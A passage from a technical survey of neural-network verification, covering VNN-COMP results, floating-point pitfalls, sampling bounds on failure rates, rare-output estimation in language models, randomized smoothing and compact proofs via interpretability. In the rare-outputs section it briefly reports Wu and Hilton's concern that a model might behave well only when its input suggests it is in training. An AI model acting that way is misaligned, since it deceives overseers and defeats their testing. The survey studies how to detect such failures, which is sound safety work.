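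But slack only saves work when it exceeds the looseness of the bounds, and the bounds can be as loose as possible in a network built from a logical formula. If the network $h$ from the previous section is built from an unsatisfiable formula, it outputs 0 everywhere. The property "the output stays below 1/2" then has a slack of 1/2, half the range that such a network can cover. Yet linear relaxation only proves that the output is at most 1, whatever the formula. The verifier therefore has to split the problem into cases, and unless P = NP, no fast rule for choosing splits keeps the number of cases polynomial for every formula.

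### Certified accuracy and timeouts

Researchers mostly test verifiers on image classifiers. The verifier takes a test image that the network classifies correctly and tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image within a stated distance. A distance of 2/255, for example, means each colour value can change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds.

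Certified accuracy is a threshold-level answer. It is a rigorous lower bound on the share of test images where no change within the stated distance can make the network fail, though the network may fail on many other images. The proof for each certified image covers every permitted change.

Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed a benchmark to the 2026 competition, trained six networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains larger photographs in 200 classes. A timeout counts as a failure to certify, even though the property may be true. The last column therefore adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy to show the highest that the true robust share could be.

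| Data and distance | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Robust share at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
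| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

At 2/255, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one could still be more robust, because the tool left one image in seven undecided. The ranges overlap for the other two pairs as well, so the results don't show which network is more robust in any of the three. They do show that at 2/255 both networks are robust on at least 60 percent of the test images and less than 75 percent, but not whether either reaches 70 percent.

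Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. Those runs alone add up to almost 35 days of computing.

### The competition results

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores nothing.

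In 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances in total. Time limits ran from 20 seconds to about an hour. α,β-CROWN won, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 percent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Nearly a third of the instances came from safeNLP, a benchmark whose networks have only 4,000 parameters. Without it, the share solved is 91 percent. The winner's results on eight of the benchmarks were:

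| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | about 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
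| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Verification tools have improved substantially on the ACAS Xu benchmark, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When Katz and colleagues introduced the benchmark with Reluplex in 2017, the runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every instance, and many of the winner's proofs took about two seconds.

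Branching accounts for much of these tools' success. The entry SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, but never branches. It proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with the winner's 1,982, though it also ran on a machine without a GPU and returned results on fewer benchmarks.

Several benchmarks directly test whether approximate performance is good enough. In one, networks predict how to run a power grid, and the property to verify is that the worst violation of the physical constraints stays within a tolerance. The winner settled 68 of 69 instances. Another benchmark tests whether a network that steers a taxiing aircraft stays within a margin of a simpler linear model, and nine tools settled all 60 instances. However, the taxiing network has only four inputs, so the tolerance alone does not explain the result.

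The share solved depends heavily on who chose the instances. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it. But the proposers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark removed images that plain linear relaxation could already certify, so the tool's 80 percent solve rate understates its success on ordinary test images. The networks in the traffic-sign benchmark round their weights and intermediate values to +1 or −1. For all 36 instances solved there, the tools found counterexamples, and they proved no properties.

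A tool can give a correct answer without proving it. SobolBox, another entry, samples many inputs and refines the extremes. Its author describes its "holds" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", but it gave the right answer on all 60 taxiing instances. The organisers treat a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while the next best tool managed 123. This result deserves caution because ACT drew ten penalties on other benchmarks, and a false claim would be hard to catch on this one, where the proposers had already removed images for which an attack found a counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN gave one answer that the organisers marked wrong, on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples.

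Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same tool won the year before, solving 2,575 instances in the main track. The rise to 3,164 does not measure progress, because the main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. Both reports list fixed benchmarks, which would allow year-on-year comparison, among their ideas for future competitions.

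### The distance to language models

Kimi K2, an open language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the 2026 competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models.

Language models are harder to verify partly because of their size, but also because they are transformers. Transformers multiply and exponentiate intermediate values, and these operations are harder to enclose between lines than simple nonlinear functions. The competition's vision transformers are small. Their proposers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. α,β-CROWN still failed on 77 of 200 instances, and the networks classify only about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

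The safeNLP benchmark concerns language, but its proofs cover only the network that classifies sentences after a language model, Sentence-BERT, has turned them into numbers. That network has a single layer of 128 hidden neurons and decides from 30 numbers whether, for instance, the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A proof shows that the network gives the same answer for every point in a box around the known rewordings of a sentence. It does not show whether a new rewording will land inside the box, because that depends on Sentence-BERT.

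Randomized smoothing reaches larger image classifiers than these tools do, at the price of a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

### Training for verifiability

Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. In certified training, each step computes bounds on the outputs for all inputs within the chosen distance and adjusts the weights so that even the worst value within the bounds gives the right answer. Developers usually use interval bounds because they take very little compute. The training favors weights that keep the intervals tight, which makes the finished network easier to verify.

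Training on interval bounds alone severely restricts the network. Kaulen's six networks were trained with MTL-IBP, which combines the interval objective with ordinary adversarial training, in which the network is trained on images altered to fool it. This produces networks that are more accurate but somewhat harder to verify than those from interval training alone.

Certified networks are still much less accurate than ordinary ones. Ordinary training passed 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 about a decade ago, while the certified networks reach 84 to 85 percent at a distance of 2/255 and 57 to 58 percent at 8/255. Their simpler architecture explains some of the difference from ordinary training, but it cannot explain the drop between the two distances, since the standard-width network has the same design at both distances. As the distance grows from 2/255 to 8/255, that network loses 26 points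 of ordinary accuracy, and its timeouts fall from 6.6 to 1.3 percent. The timeouts may fall partly because counterexamples are easier to find at the larger distance.

An engineer must therefore choose, for example, between a network that classifies 95 percent of images correctly but has few or no certificates and one that classifies 84 percent correctly and has certificates for 66 percent. The better choice depends on whether anyone is likely to attack the network.

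### Proofs over real numbers and execution in floating point

Most verifiers model a network as a function on real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. Rounding can break even very simple properties. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes $x/(|x| + 1)$. Over the real numbers, SoftSign never falls as $x$ rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when $x$ rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

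Rounding errors are tiny, but they can accumulate over many layers and depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work that found these errors large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that network verifiers produce.

The competition ran into the same problem in 2025, when the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the results once with strict checks of the counterexamples and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 for the tool CORA and from 0 to 19 for the tool NNV, because near misses now counted as counterexamples and contradicted the tools' claims to have proved the properties.

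If a tolerance loosens the property itself, a verifier can prove the original property while another tool refutes the loosened one, and both are right. Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample must now meet the input constraints exactly. If the counterexample's output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it keeps its points, but the result cannot count against a tool that claimed a proof.

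One remedy is to check the program that actually runs. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the pieces and a wrong one on 3 percent. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

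Proving a stricter bound than necessary can also leave room for rounding error. Suppose a verifier proves over the real numbers that the output never exceeds 0.999, and a separate analysis proves that rounding never shifts it by more than 0.001. Then the running program's output never exceeds 1. The verifier also computes its bounds in floating point, so its own rounding must be accounted for too. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

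### Do the worst-case theorems describe trained networks?

Adolfi and colleagues accept that some trained networks might have internal structure, such as redundancy, that makes hard questions about them easy. But they think the evidence so far is against this, because circuit-finding methods have a mixed record. The small sets of neurons that these methods return often differ from method to method and often stop matching the network on new inputs.

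Results from verification tools suggest that at least some trained networks are easier to analyze than the worst case. One tool proved a property of the full VGG-16 network, which has 138 million parameters, in 20 minutes, which would be impossible if trained networks were as hard as the worst case. This result and the contrary finding could both be right, because the tool checked whether an output stays within a limit near one image, while the other finding concerns which of a network's neurons matter.

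Part of the explanation is that many neurons stay on or stay off throughout the region under study, so a verifier doesn't need to split on them. The competition tests this idea with ReluSplitter, which rewrites a trained network so that it computes the same function but more of its neurons can switch. This makes the property harder to prove without changing whether it is true. The two best tools still solved all 120 instances in that benchmark, while NeuralSAT and PyRAT solved 90 and 78 percent. So ease of verification depends on how the weights express a function as well as on the function itself.

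However, a tool's success on a trained network with a few thousand neurons does not show that training produced helpful structure, because tools also succeed on small networks that were never trained. Edoardo Manino built the 100 networks in the SAT ReLU benchmark from random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much as the hardness proofs do, and four tools solved every one. These networks belong to the family that makes verification NP-hard, but they were easy because they were small. VGG-16 is thousands of times larger than any of them, so success on it is better evidence, but that evidence comes from 18 instances, some of which change only a single pixel.

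Verification has mostly succeeded when the network has few inputs or when the inputs can barely change. Ferlez and Shoukry's result that verifying shallow networks takes polynomial time for a fixed number of inputs is consistent with the successes on networks with few inputs. When the inputs can barely change, most neurons can't switch on or off. Neither explanation would help with a large network and a property that covers widely different inputs. In Kaulen's experiment with perturbations of up to 2/255, a wider network of the same design had more than twice as many timeouts, even though both networks had certified training.

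The worst-case theorems therefore poorly predict what a tool can verify about a modest-sized network near a given input. Tools have no comparable record on large networks and broad properties, so it is still safer to assume the worst case there.

### Proof as a basis for safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of powerful AI systems should aim for proofs of safety, because tests can only sample the situations a system will face. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee could be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than absolute safety. Verifiers already handle threshold statements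 of this kind on a small scale.

Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof holds only for a model of the world, not for the world itself, an objection that faster verifiers would not answer. He argues that for the threats that matter most, nobody has a sufficiently accurate model of human biology or behaviour, or is likely to have one soon.

The MetaRoom competition benchmark tests whether a network keeps recognising an object as a camera moves. Its makers used a world model, a dense three-dimensional scan of a room, to compute how each pixel changes with the movement. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 instances and proved for 93 of them that the network keeps recognising the object, but the camera movements are tiny, for example a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

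## Allowing failures on a small share of inputs

An engineer who needs a spam filter to be right on 99 percent of messages can draw messages at random, run the filter on them and count its mistakes. This gives a rigorous answer, with a small and known chance that the answer is wrong, without a proof about every possible message. The number of messages she needs does not depend on how the filter works internally.

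### How many samples a failure rate takes

Let $p$ be the failure rate, the probability that the network fails on an input drawn from some distribution. Draw $n$ inputs independently and let $\hat p$ be the share on which the network fails. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance that the two differ by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

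The proof is short. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the network fails on the $i$-th input and 0 otherwise, and pick any $s > 0$. If $\hat p$ exceeds $p$ by at least $\varepsilon$, then $e^{s\sum(X_i - p)}$ is at least $e^{sn\varepsilon}$. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a value $v$ with probability at most its average divided by $v$. The draws are independent, so the average of the exponential is a product of $n$ equal factors, and a little calculus shows that each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$. Therefore

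$$\Pr(\hat p - p \geq \varepsilon) \leq e^{ns^2/8 - sn\varepsilon},$$

and $s = 4\varepsilon$ makes the right-hand side $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, hence the factor of 2.

To get an estimate within one percentage point of the true value with 95 percent confidence, we need $n = \ln(40)/(2 \times 0.01^2)$, or about 18,400 runs. Cutting the chance of a larger error from one in 20 to one in a billion takes about 107,000 runs, less than six times as many. The number of runs grows faster with precision, since halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples $n$.

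The formula doesn't depend on the network's architecture or weights, or on the number of possible inputs. The same 18,400 runs suffice for a network with three neurons and for a language model with a trillion parameters, although each run of the language model takes far more compute. We need only independent draws from the right distribution and a reliable way to tell whether each output is a failure.

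Sampling also combines well with proof. α,β-CROWN proved Kaulen's standard-width CIFAR-10 network robust on 66.0 percent of 10,000 test images. If those images are independent draws, then with 95 percent confidence, the share of new images from the same source that the tool would certify is within 1.4 percentage points of 66.0 percent.

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful for rare failures. The number of failures in $n$ runs follows a known distribution, the binomial, and a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 uses it directly. After $k$ failures, their upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the rate $p$ that solves

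$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

If the true failure rate were above this bound, the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures would be below 5 percent. The bound is therefore too low at most one time in 20, whatever the true rate is. With no failures, the sum has one term and the equation becomes $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Since $-\ln 0.05$ is nearly 3, the solution is about $3/n$.

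300 runs without a failure show that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and 3 million show that it is below one in a million. One failure in $n$ runs raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the engineer needs 4.7 million runs to show a rate below one in a million. Hoeffding's inequality alone would require 1.5 trillion runs.

### Exact counts and the last failure

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting a network's failing inputs exactly is #P-complete. The formula networks described earlier show why. The network $f$ outputs 0 at the satisfying assignments of its formula and nowhere else, so counting the inputs with output 0 means counting the satisfying assignments, which is the standard #P-complete problem.

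The exact counter runs an ordinary verifier twice on a box of inputs, once to check whether any input fails and once to check whether any passes. If some fail and some pass, it cuts the box in half and repeats. On networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, this took three to four hours with two input variables and exceeded a 24-hour limit with five.

Marzari and colleagues therefore also offer an approximate counter, CountingProVe, whose interval is correct with 99 percent confidence. It is inefficient compared with plain sampling. On one ACAS Xu network, it took 215 minutes to show that a collision-avoidance property fails on at most 2.26 percent of inputs, although the property actually holds on every input. Testing about 200 random inputs without finding a failure supports the same bound at the same confidence.

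Sampling cannot, however, reliably distinguish a failure rate of zero from a tiny one. If a formula has 100 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment, the corresponding network fails on one of $2^{100}$ binary inputs, and we would expect to draw about $10^{30}$ inputs before finding it. Three million runs without a failure correctly support the claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, but they don't show whether a failing input exists.

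No method is fast on every such network unless P = NP. Suppose we take the network $f$ for any 3SAT formula with $n$ variables, add $n$ binary inputs $z_i$, and make the output $f(x) + \sum_i (1 - z_i)$, counting an output of 0 as a failure. The new network fails only when every $z_i$ is 1 and $x$ satisfies the formula, so at most one input in $2^n$ fails. That share is positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1986 that a promise of at most one satisfying assignment does not make the problem easy either, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

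It is easy to estimate a failure rate to within a fixed distance, but NP-hard to estimate it to within a fixed factor. An estimate within a fixed factor is zero exactly when the rate is zero, and deciding whether the rate is zero is already NP-hard.

### When the inputs change

A sampled guarantee applies only to the distribution the samples came from, though a weaker version can carry over to a similar distribution. For example, if no input is more than 1,000 times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate is at most 1,000 times as high, so a bound of one in a million becomes one in a thousand. But if users send inputs that had almost no chance of appearing in the test, the guarantee gives no useful bound. In the extreme case, an adversary can send a failing input every time.

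Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give reasons to care about failures too rare to show up in testing. A widely used system may process far more inputs in use than it did in training. At one failure in a million, a billion requests produce about a thousand failures. They also suggest that a model might behave well only when its input suggests that it is in training. For that case, they propose building a distribution wide enough to give every input the model could receive in use some probability, however small, and then estimating the probability of a catastrophe under it. That probability could be far too small for ordinary sampling to detect.

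### Reaching rare failures in stages

Multilevel splitting, a technique from 1950s physics, replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). The technique needs a measure of how close an input comes to a failure, such as the gap between the right class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes.

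The procedure starts with 10,000 random inputs and keeps the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first level. The procedure copies the kept inputs until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below the level. The result is a fresh sample from the top tenth of all inputs. The procedure then keeps the top tenth of that sample to set the second level, and so on. If the sixth level is the first at which all the kept inputs are failures, the estimated failure rate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

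Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties whose truth was already known. Of these, 172 had counterexamples. Splitting found one for each of the 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion inputs found none for eight of them. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever plain sampling could produce an estimate.

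If a property has no counterexample, the levels keep rising indefinitely. The algorithm therefore stops once its estimate falls below a chosen minimum and reports zero, which does not prove that there are no counterexamples. The estimate is unbiased only if the random steps mix the inputs perfectly within each level. The score must also guide the search towards failures, but in a network built from a formula, an input that satisfies all but one of the clauses may be far from a satisfying assignment. Splitting must fail on some networks, since otherwise it would solve 3SAT. Webb and colleagues advise against relying on it when there is a capable adversary.

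### Certain bounds on a probability

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, bound the failure rate with certainty. Their branch-and-bound algorithm splits the input space into boxes and bounds the network's output on each one. In some boxes these bounds prove that every input fails, and in others that none does. The total probability of the boxes that always fail is a lower bound on the failure rate, and one minus the total probability of the boxes that never fail is an upper bound. The algorithm keeps splitting the undecided boxes, the most probable first, so the two bounds get closer to the true rate.

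The table gives their results for one property of three ACAS Xu networks, on a desktop computer without a GPU. The exact rates come from an earlier tool.

| Result | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
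| Exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact rate | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

On a related ACAS Xu problem, the algorithm needed 21 seconds on average, where an older one had needed 33 minutes.

Sampling still takes far less computing if only the failure rate is needed. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.1 million random runs would give an interval as narrow as the one-hour result for network 4,3, with a one-in-a-billion chance of error. Few engineers would run an hour-long computation to remove that chance. But the boxes also show where the failures lie, so an engineer could have a backup system take over there.

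The method slows down quickly as inputs are added. Boetius and colleagues built a series of fairness problems from US census data, in which a network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The property compares how often the network predicts this for women and for men. With seven inputs the proof took less than half an hour, and with eight it exceeded the one-hour limit. Enlarging the network to as many as 10,000 neurons had little effect on the running time in the four-input version, but Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks had learned nothing more than the small ones.

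### Rare outputs of language models

Language models have far too many inputs for methods based on boxes, so the work on their rare outputs produces estimates rather than bounds. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, used three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew the input text at random from eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or "He screamed:" followed by capital letters. They tested methods for estimating how often the model's top choice for the next token (a word or fragment of a word) would be one particular token. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured from about 4.3 billion runs. Each method was then limited to 65,536 runs, too few for most of the targets to appear even once under plain sampling.

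Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, under which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the change. If an input that produces the rare output is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, it counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. One version raises the probability of individual tokens that push the model towards the rare output. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find combinations of tokens that produce the output only when they appear together.

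Quadratic logit decomposition, the other main method, records the model's internal values just before the output on $n$ ordinary inputs, without searching for inputs that produce the target. It then splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. If the parts were also independent, any first part could go with any second part, so $n$ records would yield $n^2$ artificial ones. With 65,536 records, this would yield about 4.3 billion, enough to observe an event with a probability of one in a billion.

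Both versions of importance sampling beat the decomposition, which in turn beat plain sampling. The simpler version did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton still think methods of the second kind are needed, because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the output. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

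Importance sampling in principle gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. By Markov's inequality, such an estimate exceeds 20 times the true probability at most one time in 20. There is no similar limit on underestimates, which is awkward for safety work, and the estimate will be far too low if the search misses the inputs that matter.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. These estimates were hard to score because the loss function Wu and Hilton used is infinite when an estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton had avoided this problem by first fitting each method's estimates to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application. Parulekar and Liu replaced the loss with one that stays finite and lets the user choose how much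 more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

They also applied multilevel splitting to the model's internal values instead of its input text. These values are continuous, so they can be changed in small steps, whereas changing even one token can have a large effect. The random steps follow a probability model fitted to the internal values, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the fit. When overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally, splitting beat the decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate.

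These experiments are a long way from the failures people worry about in current language models. The inputs were random strings of independent tokens, and the "failure" was a single output token, which a developer could filter out. Wu and Hilton acknowledge both limits.

### Randomized smoothing

The guarantee so far covers typical inputs. Randomized smoothing uses sampling to get a guarantee about every input near a given one, but it requires changing the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the version of this guarantee that most later work builds on in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

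Let $f$ be any classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds random noise to the input and returns the class that $f$ chooses most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. Suppose $f$ picks "cat" for a share $p_A > 1/2$ of the noisy copies of an image. If an adversary shifts the image by $\delta$, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by $\delta$ too. For a small shift, the new distribution mostly overlaps the old one, so the share labeled "cat" can't fall very fast as the shift grows.

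How fast it can fall depends on where $f$ says "cat". By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the worst arrangement for a given $p_A$ is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with all the cats on the side that the cloud is leaving. In that case the share after the shift is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\|\delta\|$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the shift. This stays above one half as long as

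$$\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Every other arrangement is at least as good, so $g$ classifies every image within that radius as "cat". The argument depends on $f$ only through $p_A$, which we can estimate by sampling.

In practice, the procedure picks a candidate class from a small batch of noisy copies, then counts how often that class appears in a larger, fresh batch. If the network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 fresh copies as "cat", the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on $p_A$ at 99.9 percent confidence is about 0.890, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.890)$ is about 1.23. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius is 0.61. If the lower bound on $p_A$ is not above one half, the procedure returns no class.

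This does not contradict the hardness theorems, because the certificate is about the smoothed classifier $g$, not the original network $f$. $f$ may still misclassify the image we tested or one right next to it, since a few such points hardly affect the vote. Users only get the guarantee if they run $g$, which takes thousands of runs of $f$ per image. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, one in a thousand in the example.

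A certificate shows that the answer is constant, but that answer can still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses smoothing to certify regions around an adversarial image in which the smoothed classifier gives the same wrong answer.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The radius was 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. At the time, no other certified method worked on ImageNet. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the figure to 71 percent without training a new network. They put an existing image denoiser in front of an existing classifier, so the classifier received denoised images.

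Within this radius, an adversary can change one colour value by half its range, but if he spreads the change evenly over a photograph with 150,528 colour values, each can change by only 0.0013, about a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. To cover every change of up to 8/255 per value, the radius would have to be about 12. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies agree, the certified radius at 99.9 percent confidence is only $3.8\sigma$, so $\sigma$ would have to exceed 3, and noise that strong would obliterate the picture. A hundred times as many copies would raise the limit only to $4.8\sigma$.

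Other noise distributions certify regions of other shapes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) surveys these distributions and negative results about smoothing. Smoothing is still attractive when an adversary's total change is small in Euclidean terms and the network is too large for a verifier. It is much less useful against small changes to every pixel of a large image.

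### Is the model close to the best of its kind?

An engineer may also want to know whether a model is nearly as good as any model of the same kind could be. It is easy to show that it isn't by producing a better model. Testing each model on 18,400 samples settles the comparison if they differ by more than two points. Showing that the model is nearly as good as possible means proving a claim about every possible setting of the weights.

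The size of the network now matters. Suppose there are $H$ possible models, and we want to estimate the error of all of them from the same $n$ examples. The chance that at least one estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $H$ times the Hoeffding bound, so

$$n = \frac{\ln(2H/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

examples are enough. A network with only 100 weights of 32 bits each has $2^{3200}$ settings, and the formula gives 11 million examples for an error of one point. For VGG-16's 138 million weights it gives about 15 trillion. These numbers are sufficient, not always necessary, but the growth with size is typical of such guarantees.

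With enough examples, a model that is nearly the best on the sample is nearly the best overall. That leaves the problem of finding such a model, or of checking someone else's claim to have found one. For many kinds of model, the search is NP-hard.

In an interactive proof, a verifier with modest resources questions a powerful but untrusted prover. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2021) applied this idea to machine learning.

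*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives a general protocol. The verifier draws as many labelled examples as learning theory requires for the given class of models and sends them to the prover. The prover returns a model and claims that no other model in the class does much better on those examples. The two then run an older protocol for checking long computations, in which the verifier asks random questions that are very likely to expose a false claim. The verifier accepts the model only if the check succeeds. It doesn't have to search for a good model, but it needs as many examples as it would to learn one.

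Goldwasser and her colleagues showed that, for one class of functions, checking a model takes far fewer examples than learning one. For another class, the prover has to choose inputs and ask for their labels, while the verifier needs only random examples. They also constructed a class for which checking takes nearly as many examples as learning.

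## Proving average accuracy from knowledge of how a network works

A sample of 18,400 inputs gives a network's average accuracy to within one percentage point, with a small chance that the answer is wrong. Running the network on every possible input removes that chance but usually takes far too long. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to prove that average accuracy is at least some value without checking every input. To shorten the proof, they used mechanistic interpretability, which means studying a trained network's weights to work out what algorithm the network implements.

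### A transformer that finds the largest number

The network reads four integers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. It is a transformer with one attention head and no ReLUs. The head gives each of the four numbers a score, exponentiates the scores and scales them to add up to 1. Each number also has a list of 64 values, one for each possible answer, and the head averages the four lists using the scaled scores as weights. The network then adds another list of 64 values, which comes directly from the last number in the sequence, and returns the answer with the highest total.

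Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points. On average, they were right on 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

The weights implement a simple method, which is to attend most to the largest number and copy it. The score rises by about 1.24 when a number grows by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number that is 1 smaller. In the sequence 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets 53 percent of the weight, and in 40, 30, 30, 30 it gets almost all of it. Except for the smallest numbers, each number's list has its highest value at that number itself, so the network copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers and the direct contribution of the last one hardly matter.

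This description proves nothing by itself, because small deviations from it could still cause errors. Gross and colleagues therefore wrote programs that take a network's weights and return a lower bound on its accuracy, and proved that the bound holds for every network with this architecture. The proof for one particular network consists of this general theorem and a record of the program's run, so the running time measures the proof's length. If a network doesn't work as described, the bound still holds but may be too low to be useful.

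### Fewer cases to check

Consider a sequence whose largest number is $m$, whose last number is $q$, and whose other two numbers are $a$ and $b$. Let $e(t)$ be the exponentiated score of the number $t$, and let $c(t)$ be how much more its list favours some wrong answer than the right one, with the direct contribution of $q$ included. If we leave aside the small effects of position, the wrong answer leads the right one by

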